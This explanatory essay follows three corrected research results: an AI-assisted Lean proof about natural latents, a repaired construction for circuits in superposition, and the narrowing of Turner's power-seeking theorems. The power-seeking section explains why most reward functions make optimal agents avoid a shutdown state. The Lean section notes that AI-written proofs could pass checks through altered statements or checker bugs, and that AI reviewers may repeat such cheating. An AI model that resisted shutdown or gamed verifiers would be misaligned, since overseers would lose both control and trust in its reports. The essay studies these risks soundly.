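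Gillen and Harwood hoped to show that no stochastic latent could have a total error below some fixed fraction of the best of these simple options, which would have proved the conjecture. A commenter showed that this bound fails for two strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The constant and the copies each have an error of k bits, but the shared half is a natural latent with no error. A general proof therefore has to consider more deterministic latents than the constant and the copies.

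They got further with binary variables. When each variable is equally likely to be 0 or 1, only the strength of the correlation can vary. They used the algebra program Mathematica to find a formula for what seemed to be the best stochastic latent and to show that any small change makes it worse. They did not rule out a better latent further from this one, so they described the result as almost a proof. The best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the total error of this stochastic one.

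Gillen and Harwood also searched for counterexamples among other binary distributions and pairs of three-valued variables, but tens of hours of automated searching found no worse ratio. The largest ratios for three-valued variables clustered around 1.79, apart from a few higher ones that appeared only because the optimiser had got stuck. They considered this moderately strong evidence for the conjecture and suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle it in a year or two, though it was settled in seven months.

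### The Lean proof and its constants

Lorell announced a proof on 11 August 2026, nearly a year after the original claim. He had spent about a month trying out ways to have language models write proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof checker in which a computer verifies every step. The theorem states that there is a constant C such that, for any two variables with finitely many values, some function Γ of them satisfies

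H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Γ) ≤ C × [I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ)]

for every latent Λ. The left side adds up the deterministic errors of Γ. The right side contains the KL errors of Λ, written as conditional mutual information, the amount that two variables reveal about each other once a third is known. Lorell had originally aimed for something slightly weaker, because here a single Γ works against every possible Λ.

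Lorell's proof gives C = 1771. This is almost 200 times the 9 first claimed, although the comparison is inexact because the 9 applied to individual errors and 1771 applies to their sum. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 1.77 bits. For binary variables this bound is uninformative, because the better of the constant and the copy never has an error above half a bit. The theorem improves on that only when the stochastic errors total less than about 0.0003 bits. When Wentworth and Lorell offered their bounty for the conjecture, they said that a factor of 2 or 3 would be fine and that they might have to make a judgement call on a much larger one.

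Commenters who were also working with language models soon lowered the constant, posting Lean proofs with constants of 698, 517 and then 96. Within two months of Lorell's announcement, one of them had a Lean proof with a constant below 7. The same contributor published a proof of the binary case with a factor of 2, both in Lean and in ordinary mathematical prose.

Others sought lower bounds on the constant by looking for distributions in which even the best deterministic latent is much worse than a stochastic one. Lorell's tests had suggested that the true constant was about 1.84. A commenter raised the lower bound to about 1.95, and a later example, built from 30 points on a circle, raised it to just above 2. The calculation for that example uses exact fractions and interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors, but it has not been checked in Lean. If it is right, the best possible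 constant lies between 2 and 7. Larger variables do allow slightly larger ratios than Gillen and Harwood's searches could find, as they had recognised was possible.

The August 2025 existence claim is therefore a theorem again, and its constant is now small enough to be useful. It extends the translation theorem in Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper, which requires a deterministic latent, to every situation with a good stochastic one, but multiplies the error by C. The translation theorem still requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions.

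Lorell's theorem restored the claim but not the August 2025 argument, which still fails because resampling can increase KL errors without limit. Author comments on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the post with the failed proof, had explained that latents optimised without the resampling step often lacked the structure the rest of the argument relied on. The theorem establishes that a good Γ exists but gives no practical way to construct it, and Lorell said that he would very much like a constructive proof.

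### What the Lean check covers

A person who writes a proof in Lean first states the theorem and its definitions in a formal language. A relatively small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few axioms. The kernel would have rejected the mistake of August 2025, which was to drop terms from a series when they weren't small enough to drop. A commenter on the new proof had spent weeks asking a language model to prove the same conjecture without such a check. The model found and fixed flaws in its own argument dozens of times, until he could no longer tell how much of it was real.

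The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If a mistake in a definition made the deterministic error of every latent zero, Lean would accept the theorem with any positive constant, since zero is never more than a multiple of the stochastic error, and the result would establish nothing about natural latents. A file can also compile without warnings after someone has altered the theorem slightly or added an axiom, a problem that Patel (2025) raised in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, a thread on Lean's discussion forum. Programmers have written stricter checkers to catch such changes, including *SafeVerify*, which compares a submitted proof with its specification and looks for extra axioms.

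Mismatches of this kind appeared in the discussion of Lorell's theorem. A contributor extended the result to any number of observed variables, reviewed the formal statements and was happy with them. He then noticed that his proof, which Lean had correctly verified, gave a bound for latents that can be recovered from all the variables but one, when he had meant those that can be recovered from any single variable. He later added the version he wanted. In another case, a language model that audited the proof with the constant 698 reported that only one of the theorems had this constant, while the general theorems that other files would use still had 1771.

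The best evidence that Lorell's original statement is right comes from a commenter who had formalised the same conjecture before the announcement, without seeing Lorell's version or using AI. He wrote some short code to connect the two and found that Lorell's proof also proved the commenter's statement. Both statements could be wrong in the same way only if two people had independently made the same mistake. The commenter also ran Comparator, a program that tests a proof against a separate, trusted copy of the theorem and is more resistant to deliberate cheating than Lean's ordinary check. Lean's leaderboard for AI-generated proofs requires solutions to pass Comparator.

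Other checks were weaker. Another reader looked through the main definitions and thought they expressed the conjecture correctly. Someone else had a group of language models search for exploits and compare the formal theorem with the intended one, and they found no problem. A reply pointed out that a model reviewing another model's text may start to reason in the same way and repeat the cheating it is supposed to catch.

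The checker can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let a nonsensical proof of the theorem pass. Lean's developers have since patched it. Experts disagree about how much such bugs matter for AI-written proofs. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof will pass Comparator within a year and then survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. For Lorell's theorem to be false, its proof would have to be faulty and a bug like this would have to let it pass. The later proofs with smaller constants, one of them rewritten from beginning to end, make this less likely, although they share some of the same work.

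### A proof that its author had not read closely

Lorell did not include a prose version of the proof in his announcement, joking that it was unfit "for even impolite human company". He had not gone through its internal steps carefully, and called this both a drawback and a selling point of working in Lean. When a reader asked why such a simple conjecture had no common-sense proof, and whether a theory was missing or the question was unnatural, Lorell replied that he had no idea but hoped a simpler proof would provide the answer.

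Mathematicians could learn little from the proof with a constant of 1771. A commenter argued that if the true constant is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably relies on mechanisms that have little to do with why the conjecture is true. He expected a nearly tight bound to be more informative. Another commenter promised to spend as long as necessary understanding a proof once someone found a small constant.

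The proof with a constant below 7 is more likely to meet this demand. Its author published it with a blueprint, which sets out the Lean project's argument in ordinary mathematical language, and began work on a more readable version. But a small constant and a blueprint only make understanding easier. The discussion includes several confirmations that the files compile, but no explanation of the underlying reason a deterministic latent must exist.

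### A stronger version that fails

Lorell's theorem adds the three errors together, so a deterministic latent can have a larger mediation error than the stochastic one if its other errors are small enough to compensate. One commenter objected to this and wanted a stronger result that would allow only deterministic latents with no more mediation error than the stochastic one, and would bound their redundancy errors by a constant times those of the stochastic latent.

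Another reader, who said the mathematics was too advanced for him, posted a counterexample from the language model Claude Opus 5 that is short enough to check by hand. In it, X₁ is a fair coin flip and X₂ is a report of the flip that is wrong 10% of the time. The two share 0.531 bits of information, and knowing one leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other. The counterexample uses a stochastic latent that reveals X₁ with probability 1/100, regardless of how the coin landed, and is otherwise blank.

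The latent is blank 99% of the time, and when it is blank it explains nothing about why X₁ and X₂ agree, so its mediation error is 99% of 0.531, or 0.526 bits. The redundancy error is zero for X₁, which alone reveals as much about the latent as both variables together. For X₂ it is 0.01 × 0.469, or 0.0047 bits, because X₂ alone reveals less than both variables only in the 1% of cases where the latent shows the coin.

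A deterministic latent assigns a fixed value to each of the four combinations of X₁ and X₂. If all four get the same value, the latent is constant and its mediation error is 0.531 bits, just above the permitted 0.526. Otherwise, at least two combinations get different values.

The combinations can be arranged in a square, with X₁ as the row and X₂ as the column. Each side of the square joins two combinations that agree on one of the variables. If their latent values differ, someone who knows only that variable is uncertain about the latent, which adds half of 0.469 bits to the total redundancy error. If the latent isn't constant, its value must change at least twice around the square, because it has to return to its starting value. The total is therefore at least 0.469 bits for every such latent, and copying X₁ achieves exactly that.

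So the deterministic redundancy error is 100 times the stochastic one. If the latent reveals the coin only once in a million cases, the ratio is a million, so no constant can make the stronger version true. The commenter who had proposed that version agreed and began looking for a weaker one.

The counterexample does not affect Lorell's theorem, because copying X₁ gives a total error of 0.469 bits, less than the stochastic latent's 0.530. The counterexample also requires that the mediation error not increase. If it may increase by just 0.01 bits, the constant latent qualifies and has no redundancy error. If the deterministic latent may have up to twice the stochastic mediation error, the ratio of redundancy errors never exceeds 2 for any latent of this kind. The difficulty arises because a stochastic latent can randomly mix two deterministic ones in any proportion, here the constant and the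 copy, while a deterministic latent has to be one or the other.

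## Circuits in superposition: a construction its authors corrected

"Circuits in Superposition" studies how many separate computations a neural network can perform if they share neurons. Like the resampling theorem for natural latents, its result needed small errors to stay small. The paper's error estimates were correct for one layer but not for several layers in a row.

A neural network processes its input in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights and adds them up. Under the common ReLU rule, it outputs the total if this is positive and zero otherwise. Interpretability researchers try to explain a trained network's behaviour from its weights and its neurons' outputs. Their task is harder because many neurons respond to several unrelated features instead of just one recognisable feature, such as the colour red. *Toy Models of Superposition*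 (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied how a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. The network can still tell the features apart if only a few are present at once.

A network also has to compute with its features, and researchers call the part that performs one particular computation a circuit. If circuits could overlap as freely as stored features, a large network might contain far more of them than anyone could list. Researchers have more hope of analyzing the network one circuit at a time if it can't contain more circuits than weights.

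### Packing many small networks into one

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed how to superpose circuits made of true-or-false logic gates. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extended the idea in *Circuits in Superposition* to small neural networks that perform any task. Their networks have a residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. The sizes in the last column below are made up for illustration.

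| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T | number of small networks | to be found |
| k | number of small networks active on any one input | 4 |
| m, M | neurons per layer in each small network and in the large one | 10 and 10,000 |
| d, D | width of the residual stream in each small network and in the large one | 10 and 10,000 |
| n, N | total number of weights in each small network and in the large one | depends on depth |

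Bushnaq and Mendel give each small network d random directions in the large residual stream. With D = 10,000 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical overlap of 1/√D, or 0.01, so the small networks interfere with each other only slightly. They also copy each small neuron onto about log M large neurons, roughly nine in the example, and each large neuron holds copies from many small networks. The large network recovers a small neuron's value by averaging its copies. If another active network disturbs one or two of them, the average is still nearly right.

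They concluded that the large network could hold about MD/(kmd) small ones, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the example, this is 10,000 × 10,000 / (4 × 10 × 10) = 250,000. If every small network had its own neurons, only M/m = 1,000 would fit. Each small network needs 2md = 200 weights per layer, so 250,000 of them need 50 million, a quarter of the large network's 200 million. In general, the large network needs N ≈ kTn weights. Keeping the factor of log M from their noise formula lowers the estimate from 250,000 small networks to about 27,000.

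So a network may have more features than neurons, but on this account it can't have more independent operations than weights. Bushnaq and Mendel argued for this limit from information theory, since each operation takes a minimum number of bits to specify and the weights have to hold them all. They also pointed out that the large network's weights are a sum of contributions from the small ones, which might make it possible to recover each circuit separately. Apollo Research, where they did the work, was already trying out a method for doing so.

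### The error that the proof left out

Bushnaq and Mendel wrote that they would "(sort-of) prove" their claim by induction. They assumed that after a given layer the residual stream holds the correct values for every small network plus a small error δ, and set out to show that the same is true after the next layer.

When a small network reads from the residual stream, it receives its own correct input, interference from the other active networks, and any part of δ that points in its directions. Bushnaq and Mendel wrote down all three terms. In their error analysis, they bounded the interference and the misfiring of shared neurons but never estimated what the next layer does to δ. This gap in the proof turned out to matter. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) reported that the calculations for networks with several layers were wrong and that errors in the original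 construction grow too fast.

Only the k active circuits hold correct values, but errors can appear in all T circuits. Switching a circuit off sets its values to zero but leaves its weights in place, and these pass on any noise that reaches them. On average, a fraction d/D of the squared error in one circuit leaks into another. Independent errors add as squares, so leaks from T circuits multiply the typical error by about √(Td/D) per layer unless something suppresses it. This factor is above 1 whenever superposition is necessary, because superposition is only necessary when Td is larger than D.

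Suppose the example network holds only 5,000 small networks, five times as many as would fit without sharing. The factor is √(50,000/10,000), or about 2.2. After the first layer, the typical error in an idle circuit is √(kd/D) = 0.063, compared with a correct signal of about 1. The error passes 1 by the fifth layer, so the outputs are then mostly noise.

Linsefors and Bushnaq derived this growth rate for a simplified network without a residual stream and didn't calculate a separate one for the 2024 design. In a later forum comment, Bushnaq traced his mistake to the weights that write results back into the residual stream. He had built these weights by summing a separate read-out for every circuit, an operation he now considers extremely noisy.

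Hänni and colleagues' earlier work on logic gates included layers dedicated to error correction. But that method relies on knowing which values are allowed. A network can round 0.9 to 1 if the only options are 0 and 1, but it can't correct errors this way in a circuit that computes with continuous values.

### The repair

Linsefors and Bushnaq's new construction embeds T circuits of width d in a network with D neurons per layer. It spreads each circuit neuron over S network neurons, and no two circuits share more than one network neuron for any position. This limits how much one circuit can disturb another.

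They suppress noise with the flat part of the ReLU. They require an idle circuit's neurons to output exactly zero, even when their inputs change slightly. A large neuron that serves only idle circuits then stays off and blocks incoming noise, so noise can pass only through the small share of neurons that active circuits use.

The idle circuits still pick up an error of about √(kd/D) from the active ones in every layer, and some of it returns to the active circuits in the next layer. But the idle circuits no longer accumulate errors. The active circuits receive a similar amount of new noise each time, so from layer 2 onwards their error at layer l is about √((l − 1)kTd²/D²). With 5,000 circuits and all constants set to 1, the errors are:

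| Layer | Without suppression | With the new construction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 3.54 | 0.32 |

The error still grows, but it wouldn't match the signal until about layer 51.

Setting M = D and m = d makes the two scaling claims easy to compare, again without constants and logarithms:

| | 2024 post | 2025 post |
|---|---|---|
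| Maximum number of circuits | D²/(kd²) | D²/(k²d²) |
| In the example | 250,000 | 62,500 |
| Errors over several layers | not bounded | grow with the square root of depth |

The extra factor of k comes from requiring every circuit to work on every input. If only the typical error has to be small, the 2025 limit is also D²/(kd²). The main claim, that capacity grows with the number of weights, therefore still holds, although the construction meant to prove it failed. Storage capacity, by contrast, grows exponentially with D. By Linsefors and Bushnaq's formula, the example network could store the features of nearly four trillion circuits if it never had to compute with them.

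The correction also affects how researchers should test these ideas. The largest error first appears in layer 2, so training a toy network with only one computing layer does not reward it for suppressing that error. Linsefors trained some one-layer networks, and their circuits spread over many neurons. When she added noise to the inputs to imitate a later layer, each circuit used only a few. She called this result preliminary, partly because she had probably trained the networks with the wrong loss function.

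### Who found the fault, and when

The first public account of the problem is a comment under *Circuits in Superposition*, apparently by Linsefors. For one layer, she got the same noise as the original authors, Bushnaq and Mendel, but she found that it "grows too much from layer to layer". She added that Bushnaq had suggested a different embedding that seemed to work, and promised a publication.

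The follow-up appeared on 30 June 2025, at least seven months after the first post, which forum users were already linking to by 20 November 2024. The lag was shorter than the gap between the posts because it ends with Linsefors's comment.

Another reader had come close to finding the same problem when they asked why the noise formula counted all T circuits when only k were active. They proposed an alternative containing the term Tδ, the combined effect of small errors in every circuit. The reply was that the formula would need T even if δ were zero, because all the circuits' directions overlap with those of the active ones. The reader then reworked the calculation with δ set to zero "for simplicity" and confirmed the formula for one layer. Neither the reader nor the person who replied asked how a nonzero δ would affect the next layer.

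The first post now has a correction notice near the top, dated 12.08.2025. If the day comes first, that is 12 August, about six weeks after the follow-up. According to the notice, some of the mathematics is wrong, but the main conclusions hardly change. It points to a fixed version but doesn't identify the faulty step, and the original derivation remains unchanged below it.

The notice describes the scaling claim fairly but omits a narrower change. Bushnaq and Mendel had written that small networks could take each other's outputs as inputs, so their framework could represent arbitrary circuits. Linsefors and Bushnaq warned that their result might not carry over so easily to interacting circuits.

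### Testing the repaired construction

Before publishing the new mathematics, Linsefors checked it with a small hand-coded model and found another mistake. The error calculation assumed that the noise in an idle circuit did not depend on which active circuits it shared neurons with. This assumption is false when the same circuits share neurons in every layer, and the errors are then much larger. She and Bushnaq therefore reshuffled the neuron assignments at each layer.

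A larger test followed in December 2025, in *Rotations in Superposition*. Bushnaq and his collaborators set the weights of a network 1,000 neurons wide by hand so that it would run 557 circuits, each four neurons wide. If the circuits had not shared neurons, 250 would have fit. Each circuit was supposed to rotate a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle five times when switched on, and otherwise to output nothing.

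With up to three circuits active, the average circuit did better than guessing for the first three rotations. With one active, all 557 succeeded on at least the first two rotations. With two active, all succeeded on the first rotation, but at least one failed on the second. With three active, at least one failed on the first.

Squared errors should have grown in proportion to depth, but they grew faster. The calculations assume that noise never becomes strong enough to switch on a neuron that should be off. Once noise switches one on, that neuron lets through more noise, which switches on others. The team called this chain reaction a "seizure".

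The rotation circuits in the test also violated one of the four conditions in the June post, that different circuits' weights be uncorrelated, and the team changed the embedding so that this condition was no longer necessary. The test also showed that the list omitted a condition the repaired construction already needed, so the team added it. An active circuit must not amplify errors in its own values, because otherwise even a tiny error can overwhelm the signal in a deep enough circuit.

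For one active circuit, the formula D²/d² gives a limit of 62,500, more than a hundred times the number in the test. The formula describes very wide networks and leaves out constants, so the test doesn't contradict it, but the formula is not much use for predicting the limit of a network this size. One author told a reader that the framework worked when T(d/D)² was below 0.004. For this network, that means fewer than 250 circuits, and 250 would fit without any sharing. If the same threshold holds for a network ten times as wide, that network could run up to 25,000 circuits, compared with 2,500 without sharing.

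A reader of the series has since found a different construction, described in *Ping pong computation in superposition*, that produces no noise but allows only one active circuit at a time. Bushnaq doubts that real models come anywhere near the theoretical limit. In very early results from decomposing the weights of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, the number of simple circuit pieces he found rarely exceeded the number of neurons in a layer.

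## Power-seeking theorems: what was proved and how the claim was narrowed

An AI system built to make paperclips and one built to cure a disease would both do better with more money and computing power, and neither would achieve much if switched off. Alignment researchers call steps that help with many different goals convergently instrumental, and they call the idea that capable AI systems will tend to take such steps instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro argued for it informally in a 2008 essay on the basic drives of AI systems, and well-known AI researchers were still disagreeing about it in public in 2019.

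In December 2019, Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, put a paper on arXiv and explained it in a LessWrong post titled "Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs". He has never reported a mistake in the proofs, but they didn't establish what that title claimed. The published version, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), has different theorems.

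### Power as average success

The forum post, now called *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, starts from the everyday idea that power is the ability to achieve goals in general. Money gives people power because it helps with so many goals, though banknotes would do little for somebody living alone near Alpha Centauri. Turner's formal measure, which he writes in capitals as POWER, applies this idea to the states of an MDP. One draws a reward function at random, works out how well an optimal policy would do from a given state, and averages the result over many such draws:

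POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, V\* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

In the simplest version, the states' rewards are independent and identically distributed (IID), each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent can choose between candy, chocolate and a hug, and then keeps its choice forever. It picks the option with the highest reward. The highest of three such rewards averages 3/4, so the starting state has a POWER of 3/4. With n options, POWER is n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 when there is only one option and approaches 1 as n grows.

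An action seeks POWER compared with another action if it leads, on average, to a state with more POWER. Which action does so can depend on the discount factor, γ. If two roommates agree that one will choose today's ice cream shop and the other will choose where they live next year, the first gains more POWER when γ is close to 0 and the second when it is close to 1. An agent can also gain POWER at one step and use it up at the next, as people earn money to spend it. Turner therefore wanted to know what most optimal agents would do when choosing between more POWER and less, and never expected to prove that they always gain or keep it.

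To make "most" precise, he defined an action's optimality probability as the chance that it is optimal for a randomly drawn reward function. Some sceptics had argued in similar terms. In the 2019 debate, Tony Zador wrote that killing all humans would be optimal in a set of scenarios "close to a set of measure 0", meaning that such scenarios had practically zero probability.

### The waiting game

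Turner's main example adds a fourth state, called wait. From the start, the agent can take the candy at once or move to wait, which is the only way to reach the chocolate or the hug. The candy, the chocolate and the hug are end states, where the agent stays forever.

Write C for the candy's reward, W for the reward in the waiting state and M for the larger of the other two. Per step, candy is worth C and waiting is worth (1 − γ)W + γM. Since C is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below a given number in that range is the number itself. The probability that waiting is optimal is therefore the average value of waiting:

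(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 2/3 = 1/2 + γ/6

An agent that ignores the future is equally likely to take the candy or wait. At γ = 0.5, the probability of waiting is about 58%, and it approaches two thirds as γ approaches 1. This is because a very farsighted agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, each of the three end states is equally likely to be the best, and two of them require waiting.

Waiting is also the POWER-seeking action, because the waiting state has a POWER of 2/3 and the candy state has a POWER of 1/2. In this game, the action that gains more POWER is also more likely to be optimal. The 2019 post presented this as a general rule.

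### What the 2019 theorem left out

The rule rested on the last theorem in the first version of the paper. Shah explained in a comment under Turner's follow-up post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, that the theorem divides a state's POWER among the courses of action that are optimal for at least one reward function. Each course contributes the probability that it is optimal, multiplied by the average reward it yields when it is optimal. Under the theorem, a set of courses that contributes 2K times as much POWER as another is at least K times as likely to be optimal.

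For a farsighted agent in the waiting game, the best end state has an average reward of 3/4. Chocolate and the hug together contribute 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and candy contributes 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The first contribution is twice as large, so K is 1, and waiting is at least as likely to be optimal as taking the candy. But the calculation already used the probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Turner called the relationship "a bit tautological", since nobody can calculate the contributions without first knowing what the theorem is supposed to show.

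A more useful theorem would start by comparing the POWER of the two states the agent could move to next, which one can often estimate by counting options. Turner's follow-up post has an example, suggested by Shah, in which this comparison gives the wrong answer. A school leaver can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. Trade school graduates can still go to college. Only careers bring a reward, and the school leaver cares a lot about the future but prefers to start the best career sooner.

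| First step | Careers still open | POWER | Probability that it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| College | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Trade school | 3 | 3/4 | 1/3 |

Trade school leaves more careers open, but the best career requires college for two thirds of reward functions, and going to trade school first would only delay that career. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), states the general point as a proposition and proves it using an example with the same four numbers.

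An optimal agent in this model knows all the rewards and consequences in advance, so it doesn't need a fallback. A commenter, apparently Kosoy, suggested a different theory in which power is valuable because the agent may be wrong about the world. A well-connected position would leave other routes open if one were blocked.

Turner credited Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy with finding what he called an interpretive mistake. The theorem was true, but he had read too much into it. He toned down the original post and published the follow-up. The first version of the paper is dated 3 December 2019, and a newsletter of 26 December linked to the follow-up, so the follow-up appeared at most 23 days after the paper.

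At that point Turner still thought there was a good chance of proving, in full generality, that an agent starting from a given state tends to move to states that give it more control over the future. The college example already refutes the literal claim, because trade school offers more control from the same starting point. A year later he wrote that it could not be proved in full generality.

### From "Provably" to "Often"

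In December 2020, Turner completely rewrote the post for LessWrong's review of the best writing of 2019 and retitled it "Seeking Power is Often Robustly Instrumental in MDPs". In *2019 Review Rewrite*, he explained the changes and admitted that the first version had rested partly on a result he had misinterpreted.

The important change to the title was from "Provably" to "Often". Turner also adopted the term "robustly instrumental", meaning useful for many different goals, after Andrew Critch objected to "instrumental convergence" by asking what was "doing the converging". Optimal policies are fixed once the rewards are, and nothing in the theory approaches a limit in the way the word suggests. Turner made the change although he knew that readers were used to the older term. He later went back to the older term but kept "Often", and the post is now called "Seeking Power is Often Convergently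 Instrumental in MDPs".

### A counterexample with skewed rewards

In the college example, both first steps can lead to the same careers. The rewritten post has a counterexample without this overlap. From state 1, the agent can go up to state 2 and stay there forever. It can also go right to state 3, which leads to state 4, where it chooses between state 5 and state 6 and then stays in the one it chose. Going right gains more POWER because state 2 offers no choices.

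With uniform rewards, going up is optimal with probability 1/2 − γ²/6, so it is never the more likely choice. Turner instead drew each reward from a distribution in which the probability of a reward below x is x². High rewards are then common, but a tail of low ones pulls the mean down to 2/3, below the median of 0.71.

In a skewed distribution like this one, a single draw is higher than an average of several more often than not. An average of many independent rewards will be close to 2/3, and a single reward exceeds 2/3 with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. State 2 gives the agent a single reward repeatedly, while the path to the right combines the rewards of three states. For a shortsighted agent, this advantage of State 2 can outweigh the benefit of a choice two steps later.

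According to the post, going up has about a 91% chance of being optimal when γ is 0.12. The formula that Turner gives for this probability doesn't support that figure. Writing R₃ for the reward in state 3, and so on, the reward per step from going right is

Y = 0.88 R₃ + 0.1056 R₄ + 0.0144 max(R₅, R₆).

The agent goes up if the reward in state 2 is at least Y, which happens with probability 1 − E[Y²]. The mean of Y² is about 0.491, so the probability is about 51%. No other discount factor would bring it to 91%. For every discount factor, the mean of Y is at least 2/3, so the mean of Y² is at least 4/9 and the probability is at most 5/9, or about 56%.

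The counterexample still holds, but by a small margin. Going right leads to a state with a POWER of 0.683, compared with 0.667 for state 2, but is slightly less likely to be optimal. This refutes the general rule but does not support Turner's statement that "the vast majority of agents" go up. The effect also requires a shortsighted agent. When γ is above about 0.43, going right is more likely to be optimal, and that probability rises to two thirds as γ approaches 1.

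Different reward distributions thus favour different actions in the same diagram of states and arrows, even with the same discount factor. Turner and his co-authors concluded that the diagram alone does not determine whether the POWER-seeking action is more likely to be optimal, so they looked for conditions strong enough to guarantee that it is.

### Conditions under which the claim holds

The sixth arXiv version of the paper, dated 2 December 2020, contains two kinds of guarantee. Both require IID rewards, but the rewards no longer have to be uniformly distributed.

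One theorem concerns agents with a discount factor close to 1. If two actions lead to separate sets of end states, and one set is larger, the action leading to the larger set gains more POWER and is more likely to be optimal. Turner illustrates this with a game of noughts and crosses in which the rewards for final positions are random and don't depend on who wins. At one point, five of the agent's moves would end the game immediately, and a sixth would leave five other final positions within reach. Each of the ten final positions is equally likely to be the best, so the sixth move is optimal with probability 50% and each of the others with probability 10%.

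The same counting applies to shutdown. In a small textbook grid world, the agent can settle permanently in any of eleven states, and Turner lets one of them represent being switched off. For any IID distribution, ten in eleven reward functions have farsighted optimal policies that avoid shutdown, however complicated the steps needed to prevent it. This fraction gets closer to 1 as the number of end states grows.

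The other guarantee covers every discount factor but requires a closer match between the two actions. The futures available after one action must include a step-by-step copy of all those available after the other, plus at least one more future. The timing has to match because a shortsighted agent cares about which rewards come first. The skewed counterexample doesn't meet this condition because state 2 keeps the agent in the same state at every step, and no path to the right does that.

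Turner warned readers to be careful when applying these results, because they have to know what the agent can do. For example, driving to the nearest airport is a good first step towards most places on Earth, but not for someone whose private jet can take off from home. Turner therefore found it easier to show that a small set of outcomes, such as a single shutdown state, is rarely optimal than to identify what most agents would do instead.

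The guarantees are also comparative. If one action leads to two end states and three other actions lead to one each, a farsighted agent is more likely to choose the first than any other single action, but it will still choose one of the other three 60% of the time.

### Replacing IID rewards with symmetry

Turner originally assumed IID rewards to exclude what he called silly situations, such as a world in which only candy ever has a reward. Eating the candy is then always optimal, no matter how many options waiting would open up. But designers of real tasks don't choose rewards independently and at random, as the 2020 version of the paper acknowledged. Turner and his coauthors thought they couldn't prove much of interest without the assumption, because a suitably chosen distribution can favour any action.

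Turner and colleagues avoided it by considering a reward function together with all its rearrangements. Suppose the waiting game gives a reward of 1 for candy and 0 for everything else. Moving the 1 to each of the five states in turn gives five arrangements. In one, a farsighted agent takes the candy. In two, it waits, because the reward is attached to chocolate or the hug. In the other two, the reward is attached to the start or the waiting state, which the agent only passes through, so its long-run average reward is zero whatever it does. Twice as many arrangements therefore favour waiting as favour taking the candy, even though the original reward function favours candy.

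This works for any set of rewards because the rewards can be swapped between end states. If candy has the highest reward of the three end states, swapping its reward with chocolate's makes waiting optimal. Different arrangements of rewards remain different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements favour waiting as favour candy. Swapping candy's reward with the hug's gives another set of arrangements that favour waiting, which accounts for the ratio of two to one. The argument relies on a symmetry of the environment, since swapping candy and chocolate as end states changes nothing else that matters in the long run.

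The main theorem of the published paper generalises this argument. It assumes that the agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited time, so that only its long-run behaviour matters. That behaviour may mean staying in one state or moving around a group of states, and the theorem describes it by how often the agent visits each state. Take two sets of such patterns, A and B, that are available from the agent's starting state. The theorem has two conditions:

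- A contains a copy of B, meaning that exchanging certain pairs of states turns every pattern in B into a pattern in A.
- The patterns in A and B share no states with any other pattern that could be uniquely optimal.

Then any probability distribution over reward functions can be turned into others by rearranging the rewards among the states. Across all possible rearrangements, at least as many of the resulting distributions make the agent more likely to end up in A than in B as do the reverse. If A also contains a pattern outside the copy that could be uniquely optimal, then for at least some starting distributions, more of the rearranged distributions favor A than B.

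The second condition is necessary for the swap to work. Without it, a third pattern could use some of the same states. Exchanging the rewards could then make that pattern the best, and the agent might end up in neither A nor B.

For shutdown, B is the single pattern of staying switched off. If the agent could instead settle permanently in some other state, at least half of the non-tied rearrangements of any reward function favour avoiding shutdown.

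The theorem concerns where the agent ends up. To draw a conclusion about its next action, one must also check that the end states are reachable only through that action, as chocolate and the hug are reachable only by waiting. The college example fails this check because the three careers reachable through trade school include the two reachable through college. The theorem implies that the agent is at least as likely to end up in one of the three as in one of the two, but not which school it will attend first.

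### Corrections and generalisations

The paper changed so much between 2019 and 2021 that a reader comparing the versions could easily mistake an improvement for an admission of error.

| Version | Title | Main result | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arXiv version, December 2019 | "Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power" | Contributions to POWER limit how optimality probabilities can differ | IID and uniform |
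| Sixth arXiv version, December 2020 | "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" | Conditions under which the action that seeks POWER is more likely to be optimal | IID |
| NeurIPS paper, 2021 | "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power" | Similar conditions, with conclusions about most rearrangements of the rewards | Any distribution |

The correction replaced the general rule with stated conditions. It began with softer wording in December 2019 and ended a year later with counterexamples and new theorems.

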